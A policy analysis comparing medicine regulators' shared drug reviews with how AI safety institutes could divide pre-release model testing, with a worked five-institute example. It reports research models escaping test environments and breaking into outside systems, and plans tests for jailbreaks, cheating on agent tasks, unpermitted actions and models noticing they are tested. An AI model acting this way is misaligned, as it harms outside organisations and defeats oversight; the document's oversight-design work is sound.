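The case for wider sharing is that members without access otherwise depend on what companies choose to publish. Holz makes a similar complaint in *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, and nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified this. Sharing results from pre-release tests wouldn't fully solve that problem, since a research model may do damage even if it is never close to release.

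Secrecy between governments and companies has the same drawback. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that under the American framework outsiders would have to take the word of the White House and the companies about what happened. A foreign institute is in much the same position as the American public, although its government may have to deal with the model's effects on its own hospitals and banks.

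Wider sharing would also let more people check the tests. Another institute with access to the records might notice problems such as the mistake in Singapore's maths score and the conflicting figures for o1. Thurnherr worries that institutes that avoid all duplication may end up with a "monoculture" in which everyone depends on the same methods. Sharing reports could add to this risk by making repeat tests seem less necessary.

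The first argument against wider sharing is that reports may leak. Suppose each institute has a 1% chance of leaking a given report, independently of the others. The chance of a leak is about 2% with two institutes and 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, with all ten members. The 1% is invented, and real institutes differ, so one careless member could add more risk than several careful ones. The damage depends on what leaks. A summary showing that a model is better at hacking than its predecessor would do little harm if it leaked a week after the model's release, but the transcript of a successful attack might be useful to attackers for months.

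Developers may also cooperate less if the institutes share test results more widely. There is little evidence on how strongly they would react. Anthropic says that testing by the two institutes helped it find weaknesses and strengthen its safeguards, so it would lose something by withdrawing. But it can get that benefit from two skilled institutes without letting eight more read the findings, and a new developer with less to gain might refuse from the start.

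Timing seems the easiest thing to compromise on. Most of the commercial objection no longer applies once the model is on sale, so the developer could agree in advance that the institutes may send their finished report to the other members on release day. For o1, released on 5 December 2024, that would have given Canada and Japan the results 13 days sooner. Unlike an Access peer reviewer, they still couldn't have influenced the tests, but they would have had an independent account of the model on the day their citizens could start using it.

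## What each agency does with shared findings

Agencies in Access finish the shared part of a review before any of them makes a decision. Under the target timetable, most then have between 45 and 75 days to make their own decisions using the common reports. An AI institute that receives another institute's test results usually has no such decision to make, and most governments have no other body that must make one.

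### From joint reports to national decisions

During those last weeks, an agency may take the drug to a committee of outside experts. The MHRA, for example, consults its expert advisory groups and the Commission on Human Medicines when it sees a need. Agencies can tell each other what their committees advised. Each agency also agrees on the label with the company under its own country's law.

Each agency then tells the company's local office whether it may sell the drug, and publishes its own assessment. Under the Access Consortium's procedures, one country's approval or refusal does not affect what the others decide or when they decide it. If Singapore refuses a drug, Australia can still approve it the following week, and the company deals with the refusal under Singaporean rules.

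The agencies will have influenced each other during peer review, but none has to follow another or wait for it. If they can't agree about a serious problem in the data, they can ask for more information and review the drug further.

Agencies can also disagree before the review starts, when some grant a drug priority status under the Promise pilot and others refuse. For example, Australia and Canada might accept a request and review the drug together, while Switzerland doubts that the drug is enough of an advance and reviews it separately.

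By the earlier estimate, three agencies sharing an application do the work of 1.56 full reviews between them. If the group splits, so that two share and the third works alone, the total rises to 2.28. The Access Consortium describes the national criteria as very similar, so such splits should be uncommon.

### Three kinds of approval for one trial

The first Orbis review, of lenvatinib and pembrolizumab for endometrial cancer, ended on 17 September 2019 with three legally different approvals. All three agencies had to decide without knowing whether the treatment would help women live longer, because the trial had shown only that it could shrink tumours.

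The FDA used accelerated approval, which it can grant when an early measure such as tumour shrinkage is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must usually confirm the benefit later, and the approval may depend on the result. Australia granted provisional registration, which lasts for a limited time and is conditional on a plan for further studies. Australia had created this route in March 2018, and this was the second approval to use it. Canada approved the combination subject to commitments the companies would carry out after it went on sale.

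According to The Cancer Letter, the three agencies asked for the same confirmatory trial, so the companies didn't have to run a different study for each country. The differences in legal form would matter more if that trial were late or disappointing. A time-limited Australian registration expires unless the regulator extends it or the company obtains full registration, whereas an American approval normally stays in force until someone acts to end it.

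### Atezolizumab: one set of results, two cut-offs

The agencies disagreed more seriously over atezolizumab (sold as Tecentriq), which the FDA reviewed under Orbis with Australia, Brazil, Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The drug blocks PD-L1, a protein that helps some tumours avoid attack by the immune system. Its maker wanted to sell it as a treatment to keep a type of lung cancer from coming back after surgery and chemotherapy.

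The FDA (2021) approved this use in October for patients with PD-L1 on at least 1% of their tumour cells. The company asked Canada for the same 1% threshold, but Health Canada's *Regulatory Decision Summary for Tecentriq* records an approval only for patients at 50% or above. The MHRA also chose 50% in January 2022, and the TGA's *TECENTRIQ (Roche Products Pty Ltd)* gives the same threshold for Australia. A patient with PD-L1 on 20% of tumour cells therefore fell within the approved use in the United States but not in Canada, the UK or Australia.

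All of them reviewed the same trial, in which 1,005 patients received either atezolizumab or supportive care. The table covers the patients with stage II to IIIA cancer. The hazard ratio compares how fast patients in the two groups relapsed or died, so 0.66 means the rate was about a third lower with the drug.

| Tumour cells with PD-L1 | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval | Status of the analysis |
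|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 0.66 | 0.50 to 0.88 | main analysis |
| 50% or more | 0.43 | 0.27 to 0.68 | planned in advance, secondary |
| 1% to 49% | 0.87 | 0.60 to 1.26 | exploratory |

The first row combines the other two. The standard error of the logarithm of a hazard ratio is roughly the difference between the logarithms of the confidence interval's two ends, divided by 3.92. That gives 0.24 for the high group and 0.19 for the low group. Averaging the logarithms of the two hazard ratios, each weighted by one over its squared standard error, gives −0.42, or a hazard ratio of 0.66. The good overall result is what one would expect from a large benefit in one group and a small or absent benefit in the other.

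Health Canada's reason was that the improvement came mainly from the high group. It pointed out that patients in the low group went a median of 32.8 months without relapse on the drug and 31.4 months without it. These patients had already had surgery, which cures some people, and the treatment can last a year and cause nerve damage or thyroid problems. An uncertain gain of about six weeks is harder to justify for them than for someone with no other options.

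The FDA's announcement gives all three hazard ratios but no reason for including the low group. There is a respectable case for including it, because the company had designed the trial to test everyone at 1% or above, and the drug passed that test. Anyone who divides a trial into enough subgroups will also find one where the drug seems to fail. The two groups differ by 2.3 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 50 if this were the only split examined. The interval for the low group runs from a 40% reduction in the rate to a 26% increase, so the trial can't rule out a worthwhile benefit.

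Longer follow-up hasn't settled the matter. *Precision Perioperative Treatment for Resectable Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* gives hazard ratios after at least five years of 0.70 for everyone at 1% or above and 0.48 for the high group. The same back-calculation gives about 0.89 for the low group, close to the earlier estimate. This supports Health Canada's position more than the FDA's, but the implied interval still includes a useful effect.

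The threshold also affected public funding. In Australia, a separate body, the Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee (PBAC), advises the government on which drugs to subsidise. According to PBAC's *Public Summary Document* (2022), the company accepted that the group it wanted subsidised, at 1% or 50%, would depend on the TGA's final wording.

### Judging a disagreement

The FDA and Health Canada published consistent figures for atezolizumab but differed over whether a doubtful benefit was good enough. Two competent agencies can agree on the facts about a drug and still decide differently what to do about it, without either making a mistake.

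The law may also differ. An agency with a provisional approval route can accept early evidence that another would have to reject. Available treatments differ too, so a drug that is a patient's only option in one country may be the third choice in another. Australia's regulator attributed the small differences in wording in 2019 to local healthcare and rules.

A disagreement about facts is more worrying. If one report lists 36 patients whose tumours shrank and another lists 31, the agencies used different data or definitions, or at least one of them miscounted. The reviewers should recheck such a difference before anyone decides. An agency that reaches a different decision from the others without giving a reason also deserves suspicion, because nobody can tell whether it weighed the evidence differently or overlooked some of it. Health Canada's short summary on atezolizumab is more useful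 for judging this than the FDA's announcement, although the announcement is not the FDA's full review.

Counting disagreements is much less informative. *Effect of Project Orbis participation by the Swiss regulator on submission gaps* found that 11 of 15 divergent decisions between Swissmedic and the FDA concerned new uses of existing drugs, but new uses also made up 42 of the 67 applications. The agencies disagreed on 26% of those and on 16% of the new active substances (four of 25), a gap that could easily be chance. Swissmedic says that weighing benefits against risks is one reason for such differences, which is surely true but doesn't explain why the agencies disagreed on any particular drug.

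### The companies' complaint

Divergence is a business risk for companies, and it was the most common of the listed reasons for staying out of Access in the 2022 industry survey. A company that plans for one patient group but gets approval for a smaller one in some countries has to change its labels, sales forecasts and requests for public funding.

Companies also rate the national stage lower than the shared one. Geraci, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Industry Perceptions and Experiences with the Access Consortium New Active Substance Work-Sharing*, report that of the 41 affiliates with experience of Access, 59% rated national decision-making good or excellent, compared with 78% for the work-sharing phase. Five rated national decision-making bad, and one rated the work-sharing phase bad. One affiliate wondered whether an advisory committee had needed to meet, since the meeting had delayed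 its approval while other countries went ahead.

The regulators' best reason for deciding separately is that each is responsible to its own public. If a drug harms patients in Toronto, Health Canada has to explain its decision to Canadians, and it can hardly defend itself by saying it followed the American regulator. Separate decisions also give regulators another chance to notice a mistake. If Canada had simply recognised the American approval of atezolizumab, nobody there would have had to ask whether the low group benefited.

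It is difficult to know how often this catches an outright error. The atezolizumab case was a difference of judgement, and a mistake that a peer reviewer finds in a draft is normally removed before publication. Skerritt and colleagues suggest studying whether drugs that go through Access or Orbis end up with more similar indications and safety warnings. Companies would welcome more similarity, but it would benefit patients only if the agencies had converged on the right answer.

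### What an AI test result can lead to

A drug assessment leads to a decision because the law forbids selling the drug without approval. An AI model doesn't need approval from any Network member's institute before its release, so a test result has an effect only if somebody with other powers acts on it.

The European Union's AI Office comes closest to being a regulator. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers don't need a licence under the Act, but they have duties, which are heavier for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

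Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission power to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code if necessary. It can then ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, a developer that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these powers. They resemble a medicines regulator's power to withdraw a drug already on sale more than its power to refuse approval for a new one.

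CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from a Brussels think tank, described the AI Office as the only institute with regulatory powers and predicted that the rest would "only guide regulation, not make it". That is still a fair description of the other six institutes considered here:

- Britain's institute sits in the science and technology ministry and tests unreleased models by agreement with the developers.
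- The American centre belongs to NIST, and developers submit models to it voluntarily.
- Singapore's institute grew out of a research centre, under the government body that handles digital policy.
- Japan's is part of an agency that promotes information technology. Parliament passed an AI law in 2025, but without penalties for developers.
- Canada's works within the industry department. The government's AI bill, which would have created binding duties, lapsed in January 2025.
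- Australia's is also in the industry department and advises ministers and existing regulators.

Legal power and testing experience therefore sit with different agencies. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of March 2025, the British institute had evaluated 16 models but had no power to investigate a breach of the rules, while the AI Office would have that power but had not yet evaluated any models. The AI Office has since run some of the Network's cybersecurity tests, but that is little experience for a body that may have to defend a recall against one of the world's richest companies.

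Britain could remedy this by sending its findings to Brussels, but a developer that voluntarily gives the British institute access would have good reason to object. It has little to fear from the institute, whereas the authority in Brussels can fine it. CFG made a related point about the AI Office itself, which has to win companies' trust while enforcing the law against them. Developers may therefore be least willing to have findings about an unreleased model sent to the member best able to act on them.

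The AI Office could still use a finding published after release as a reason to open its own evaluation. It would probably have to repeat the important tests, because the developer has a right to respond and would challenge results that the office couldn't reproduce.

Governments have not agreed on the level of risk at which they would act, even when they have the same test results. At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments and companies set out to develop common risk thresholds in time for a meeting in Paris the following February, but that meeting produced none. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that Britain and the EU align how they measure risks but each set their own thresholds, based on their priorities and tolerance of risk. The medicines regulators ended up with roughly this arrangement for atezolizumab, though without planning to.

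### Acting without the power to refuse

Suppose a joint report identifies two problems with a new model. When the model works as an agent, it can take over a small company's network in six of ten attempts. In routine office work, it sends private information to the wrong person in one task out of ten. A government whose institute can't block the model can still respond in several ways.

Public purchasing is the most direct way to act on shared findings, because a government needs no new law to be careful about what it buys. A ministry might respond to the second finding by letting staff use the model to draft letters but not to handle case files. Such a restriction is rather like a drug's indication, which permits the product for some purposes and not others. It covers only the government's own use, although hospitals and banks may copy it.

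A buyer needs to know which model and version the institutes tested, and with what tools. The Network's July 2025 report does not name its models, so buyers cannot use it to decide what to purchase.

The hacking result matters even to a country that never buys the model, because criminals elsewhere can use the model to attack it. The institute's most useful step is to warn the people who run power grids, hospitals and telephone networks, normally through the national cybersecurity agency. The warning need not name the model or describe the attack, because operators mainly need to know which weaknesses attackers can now exploit easily and how quickly to fix them. An institute may therefore be able to issue a warning even when confidentiality prevents it from sharing the underlying report, provided the developer's terms allow this.

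Advice to ministers can reach further, but its effect is less certain. A minister can press the developer for changes, propose a law or ask an existing regulator to investigate a particular use. Several of those regulators can reject a product or practice. A bank supervisor can object to how a bank uses a model, and the MHRA and the TGA already regulate software that diagnoses disease. When an AI model is part of a medical device, some of the agencies that share drug reviews have to make a decision about it.

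None of these routes obliges anyone to reply, which is their weakness. A company that files a drug application gets an answer, usually by a target date, and the agency publishes its reasons. But a minister who receives a worrying test report can do nothing with it, and the public may never learn whether the government judged the risk acceptable or didn't get round to considering it. A published drug decision is meant to show which of these happened.

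Separate national decisions also protect people less well from some AI risks than from a bad drug. If Health Canada refuses a drug, few Canadians will take it, whatever the Americans do. But if Canada keeps a model out of its ministries, someone abroad can still use that model to attack a Canadian hospital. Each government can reasonably set its own limit for the office leaks and accept the result. Canada's exposure to the hacking ability, however, depends largely on decisions made by the developer and the governments with power over the developer.

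## A worked example: five institutes review one AI model

The Network's members have divided tests by language and by setting, but no group of governments seems to have divided the review of a single AI model the way the Access agencies divide a drug dossier. The invented example below shows how five institutes, A to E, might do it.

### Proposals to divide the work

*Safer together*, an article by the think tank The Future Society, proposed specialisation shortly before the Network's members first met in 2024. It suggested that some institutes could concentrate on responding to incidents and others on technical tests. It also suggested that members could recognise one another's evaluations, which would save developers from repeating them. The article also gave the main argument against specialising, which is that an institute that depends on a partner in a critical area is in trouble if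 a political quarrel ends the cooperation.

The brief by Thurnherr and colleagues on Britain and the EU is more specific. Under its proposal, Britain's institute and the EU's AI Office would agree on who evaluates which systems. Britain's institute might lead on new testing methods and on the abilities of the most advanced models, while the AI Office might standardise tests and fit them into regulation. The two could jointly test models already on the market and accept each other's results. But the brief recommends working separately on tests that need sensitive information or special access to a model, so the two would not divide most pre-release testing between them.

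*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the Access pattern. It proposes that each participant in a joint exercise lead the work on at least one category of harm or family of tasks, including the scoring, and have its own access to the model and to computing power.

Their argument comes from the Network's three joint exercises, in which the leading institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Four institutes ran models in February 2025 and six in July. Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs in any exercise, so national wealth doesn't fully explain who runs the tests. The published reports may leave out some work, though, and either country may have preferred its role.

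None of these three proposals gives a timetable or explains how one institute would check another's part.

### Five institutes and five parts

Suppose a developer plans to release a closed model in five countries and agrees to a joint review beforehand. The institutes divide the subjects like this:

| Institute and part | What goes in | What the report covers | Rerun by | Read by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
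| A: hacking | puzzles and a closed practice network, safeguards off | success rate by difficulty, cost of each success, how far the model got into the network | C | D |
| B: biology | questions and laboratory-planning tasks, safeguards off | scores next to those of human experts, steps the model can help with | D | A |
| C: autonomy | long software and research tasks, some with a chance to cheat | longest tasks the model finishes, actions it took without permission | A | E |
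| D: safeguards | harmful requests and jailbreaks, safeguards on | share of harmful requests the model fulfils, hours a skilled tester needs to break each safeguard | E | B |
| E: languages | a sample of the other parts' tasks in ten languages, safeguards on | task-by-task difference from English, judge model's error rate in each language | B | C |

Each institute tests one part, reruns a sample of a second, and reads the report and logs on a third. A and C rerun each other's work because both need agents and closed environments. Having the other four institutes review every part, as in Access, would take too long for a short review.

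A and B need a version of the model without safeguards, because a refusal would hide what it can do. D and E need the version the public will get. Companies applying through Access send every agency the same data in Modules 2 to 5, but here the institutes test two versions of the model, so everyone has to know which one produced a given result.

The parts also depend on each other more than drug modules do. Weak safeguards matter most where the model is most capable, so D needs early results from A and B to know where to concentrate. If A finds in its logs that the model remarked that it was probably in a test, A refers the matter to C.

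E's part needs the most human labour. Adan and colleagues report that the judge models in the July 2025 exercise were generally least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Suppose E has 156 tasks, each in ten languages, and a person needs ten minutes to grade each record. The grading would take 260 hours, or about eight days for four people working full time, and between them they must read all ten languages. E would probably have to borrow graders from the other four institutes.

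The Network's common methods would help with only some of this, because the NAAIMES guidance fully applies to little more than B's question sets and any similar questions that E translates.

### The common file

The developer sends all five institutes one file before testing starts. It would contain:

- the exact version of the model, with and without safeguards, and 50 fixed prompts with the model's recorded answers
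- the recommended settings, including temperature, token limit and any standing instructions
- the tools, filters and memory that the finished product will have
- the developer's own test results, with prompts, logs and the judge model it used
- known faults and any incidents during development
- a separate part for each country, covering the languages and uses the developer plans to offer there

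The institutes then add their test plan and, as they go along, their own logs.

Each institute runs the 50 prompts on the first and last days. If the answers change noticeably, the developer may have altered the model in between. The institutes would have to compare the general pattern of answers, since individual answers vary even at a temperature of zero. This check would catch a careless update but probably not a deliberate swap.

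The third item is included because users use a whole product, and the model is only one part of it. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends that evaluators access a system the way its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory of earlier sessions. D and E should follow this advice, but A and B can't follow it completely because they are testing what the model could do without its filters.

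The developer's own results help testers notice a faulty set-up, but a tester who sees them early may stop looking for faults as soon as the scores match. One solution is to let only the peer reviewers open them until the testers have their first results.

### Peer review as a partial rerun

An Access peer reviewer reads a report and opens the data behind it when something looks wrong. A peer reviewer of an AI test can also rerun part of the test, preferably on different software, because a fault in shared software would affect both institutes' results.

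How much to rerun depends on the size of the gap the reviewer wants to find. In the 2024 pilot, a mistake in the test produced a score of 89.9% instead of 96.2%. Suppose the reviewer wants an 80% chance of noticing a gap that large (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. If the two institutes draw their questions independently, each needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₂(1 − *s*₂)] / (*s*₁ − *s*₂)²

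questions, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two scores. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With scores of 0.899 and 0.962, the square bracket is 0.0908 + 0.0366, or 0.1274. The squared gap is 0.00397. That makes *n* equal to 7.84 × 0.1274 / 0.00397, or about 250 questions on each side, which is 19% of the 1,319 questions in the pilot's maths test.

The reviewer can use fewer questions by rerunning ones the first institute has used and comparing the results one by one. If the only differences are correct answers that the first institute marked wrong, about 120 questions are enough. If another 2% of results change in each direction by chance, the reviewer needs about 200.

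These are favourable cases, because scores near 100% vary little. For scores around 50%, detecting a gap of the same size takes nearly 1,000 independent questions on each side. Agent tests often have only a few dozen tasks, so a reviewer has to repeat them and settle for detecting larger gaps. With 40 hacking puzzles and one attempt at each, two institutes can reliably detect a difference of about 31 points in their results on those puzzles. With five attempts at each, they can detect a difference of 14 points. Both figures assume the worst case, in which the model has an even chance of solving every puzzle.

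Suppose A reports that the model succeeded in 30% of its attempts at the 40 puzzles, while C's rerun gives 48%. They read the logs together and find that A's closed environment blocked a download that several puzzles needed. A fixes the environment, repeats those puzzles and reports 46%. C would probably have missed the fault if it had only read A's report, because the score was plausible and the description of the settings was correct.

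A rerun can also raise a false alarm. With five reruns at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, even if every test is sound. The institutes should therefore check the logs before calling a significant difference a mistake.

Some parts take far more tokens than others. Rerunning 250 short questions at 2,000 tokens each takes half a million tokens. Making five attempts at each of 40 puzzles, with a limit of 1 million tokens per attempt, could take 200 million.

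If a rerun takes about 20% as much work as the original test and a careful reading takes another 10%, the five institutes together do the work of 1.3 full reviews instead of five, which in theory saves 74%. But few institutes could or would test all five subjects alone, so most of the benefit would be a broader review rather than saved staff time.

### Thirty days instead of 180

The Access timetable allows 180 days for shared work, not counting the time the company takes to answer. Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an upgraded version in October. A 180-day review that began with the first release would have ended in December, about two months after the upgrade replaced that version.

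A 30-day review might look like this:

| Step | Days | Time allowed in Access |
|---|---|---|
| Check the common file and run the fixed prompts | 1–3 | 30 to 45 days for screening |
| Test each part | 4–14 | 90 days |
| Rerun samples and read logs | 15–19 | 25 days |
| Finish reports and send the developer one list of questions | 20–21 | 5 days |
| Developer answers | 22–25 | 30 or 60 days |
| Assess the answers, with peer review | 26–29 | 45 days |
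| Send final reports to the five governments | 30 | no fixed time |

The institutes would need at least two weeks before day 1 to agree on the plan and build closed environments. Peer review takes a larger share of this timetable than of the Access one, because computers can speed up the tests but people still have to read the logs.

Thirty days is too short for uplift studies, which have to recruit people and watch them work. Most of the language grading might not fit either. Those results could go into a second report two months after release. Governments would have the faster results when the model came out, but would get the rest while people were already using it. That is a weakness if the slower tests produce the alarming results.

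The timetable also has to fit around testing by the US government, which gets a head start of up to 30 days. If the five institutes had to wait for that to end, the developer would have to delay its release by up to another month or let the review run past the release date.

### One institute leads

In an Orbis-style version, A tests all five subjects itself. The other institutes attend its weekly meetings, read the draft reports and logs, and suggest questions for the developer. An institute that can't spare staff receives the finished reports, as a Type C partner does in Orbis.

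This would be much easier to start. The developer needs to give only one institute access to the model and sign four letters that let A share the results. A may well have planned to test the model anyway. The Network's exercises already tend towards this arrangement.

Britain would be a natural leader. Its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in April 2026 that many countries wanted to learn from the British institute after it tested Claude Mythos, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She named France, Germany and Canada as possible partners.

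However, partners without access can't rerun any tests. They might spot a cut-off answer in the logs, but they couldn't tell whether a better prompt would have doubled the score. They would also get little practice at testing, so they would struggle to take over if A lost its funding or stopped sharing. A could reduce both problems by giving each partner a few days of supervised access to rerun a sample of the tests. For a first attempt, this mixed version seems more realistic than the full five-way division.

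### Objections to the design

Under the five-way division, all five governments rely on one institute for each subject. If A is poor at drawing out a model's hacking ability, all five will underestimate it, and a rerun with A's prompts will repeat the error. C should therefore rerun the sample exactly as A ran it, then spend two days trying to beat A's score with its own prompts and tools.

The final report would give both scores. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) similarly asks developers to bring in several evaluators and encourage them to say where their conclusions differ. C would also have a working copy of the hacking tests if A ever left the group. This arrangement would not help with a danger that none of the five institutes thought to test for.

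Some members may contribute little and still receive all five reports. Access avoids this by admitting only agencies that can do a full review themselves, but the Network has already admitted its members. Adan and colleagues suspect that the way the exercises allocate work is part of the problem. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks in July 2025, but Singapore ran them and set the scoring rules. A small institute could start by rerunning a question-and-answer part, which needs little computing power, and lead a part the following year. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* discusses joint funding, which could pay for the more expensive agent tests. A member that still did nothing after a year or two could receive only the public reports.

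B can't send its questions about biological weapons to D as freely as a medicines agency sends a trial report, but it may not need to. A program that cuts off long answers or misreads correct ones will do so on harmless chemistry questions too, so D can check B's software and settings on a harmless set. For the dangerous questions, a vetted reviewer from D could travel to B and watch the test there. B would write a full report for trusted governments and a shorter one for the public, along the lines ISED recommends. But a harmless set can't show whether B's dangerous questions are good ones. Thurnherr would also withhold even the results from the wider group before release. If B's government classifies the results, the other four institutes would again have to rely on B's word.

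The design has no good way to handle a developer that declines to take part. It can offer convenience, since one file and one list of questions are less trouble than five of each. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes current international efforts as a "cacophony" and lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China among the countries that have set up institutes since the Network began. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI site, argues that similar evaluations across regions would lower companies' costs, even if only some countries made them compulsory.

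Convenience is a weak incentive, however, when a developer can avoid the work by refusing all five institutes. Governments could strengthen the incentive by asking for the joint report before they buy a model. The institutes could also begin with a newly released open-weight model, which they can test without the developer's permission. That would test the procedure, but it wouldn't give anyone a warning before the model's release.

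A developer may also update a model every few weeks after review. The medicines schemes offer little guidance on this, because Access excludes most later changes to a drug. Singapore AISI suggests using pre-release tests to build regression sets, which are fixed tests that evaluators repeat on later versions. It also suggests deciding in advance what should trigger a new assessment.

Each institute could keep 250 questions for this purpose and reopen its part if the score changed significantly on two separate runs. Requiring a second run would reduce the chance of at least one false alarm across the five parts from 23% to about 1%. The questions need answers that stay correct over time, unlike ISED's example of asking who is prime minister of Canada. Giving the model new tools should trigger a new agent test regardless of the scores, because the model may be able to do much more once it can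 send emails or run programs, even if it answers the same questions equally well.

### Which parts exist today

The table compares Access, Orbis and the AI exercises, including the American and British pre-release tests of 2024. "Partial" means the part exists only for some members, models or kinds of test.

| Working part | Access | Orbis | AI exercises | Position in AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
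| Application that starts the review | present | present | absent | institutes choose open models or ask developers for access |
| Common layout for the file | present | present | absent | members haven't agreed on a report template |
| Common methods | partial | partial | partial | guidance covers automated tests, mostly of capabilities |
| Same product for every reviewer | present | partial | partial | yes for open models, seldom for closed ones |
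| Division of one review | present | absent | partial | by language, setting and risk, for research |
| Written report on each part | present | partial | partial | accounts of single languages, with no decision in view |
| Peer review | present | partial | partial | shared logs in 2024, some second graders in 2025 |
| Independent rerun | absent | partial | present | the 2024 pilot, then Singapore and South Korea in 2026 |
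| One list of questions for the company | present | absent | absent | no published example |
| Rules for sharing confidential data | present | present | partial | separate agreements between developers and a few institutes |
| Timetable with target dates | present | partial | absent | no standing timetable |
| National decision after the review | present | present | partial | only the EU's AI Office can restrict a model |
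| Review of later changes | partial | partial | absent | no joint exercise has followed a model through its updates |
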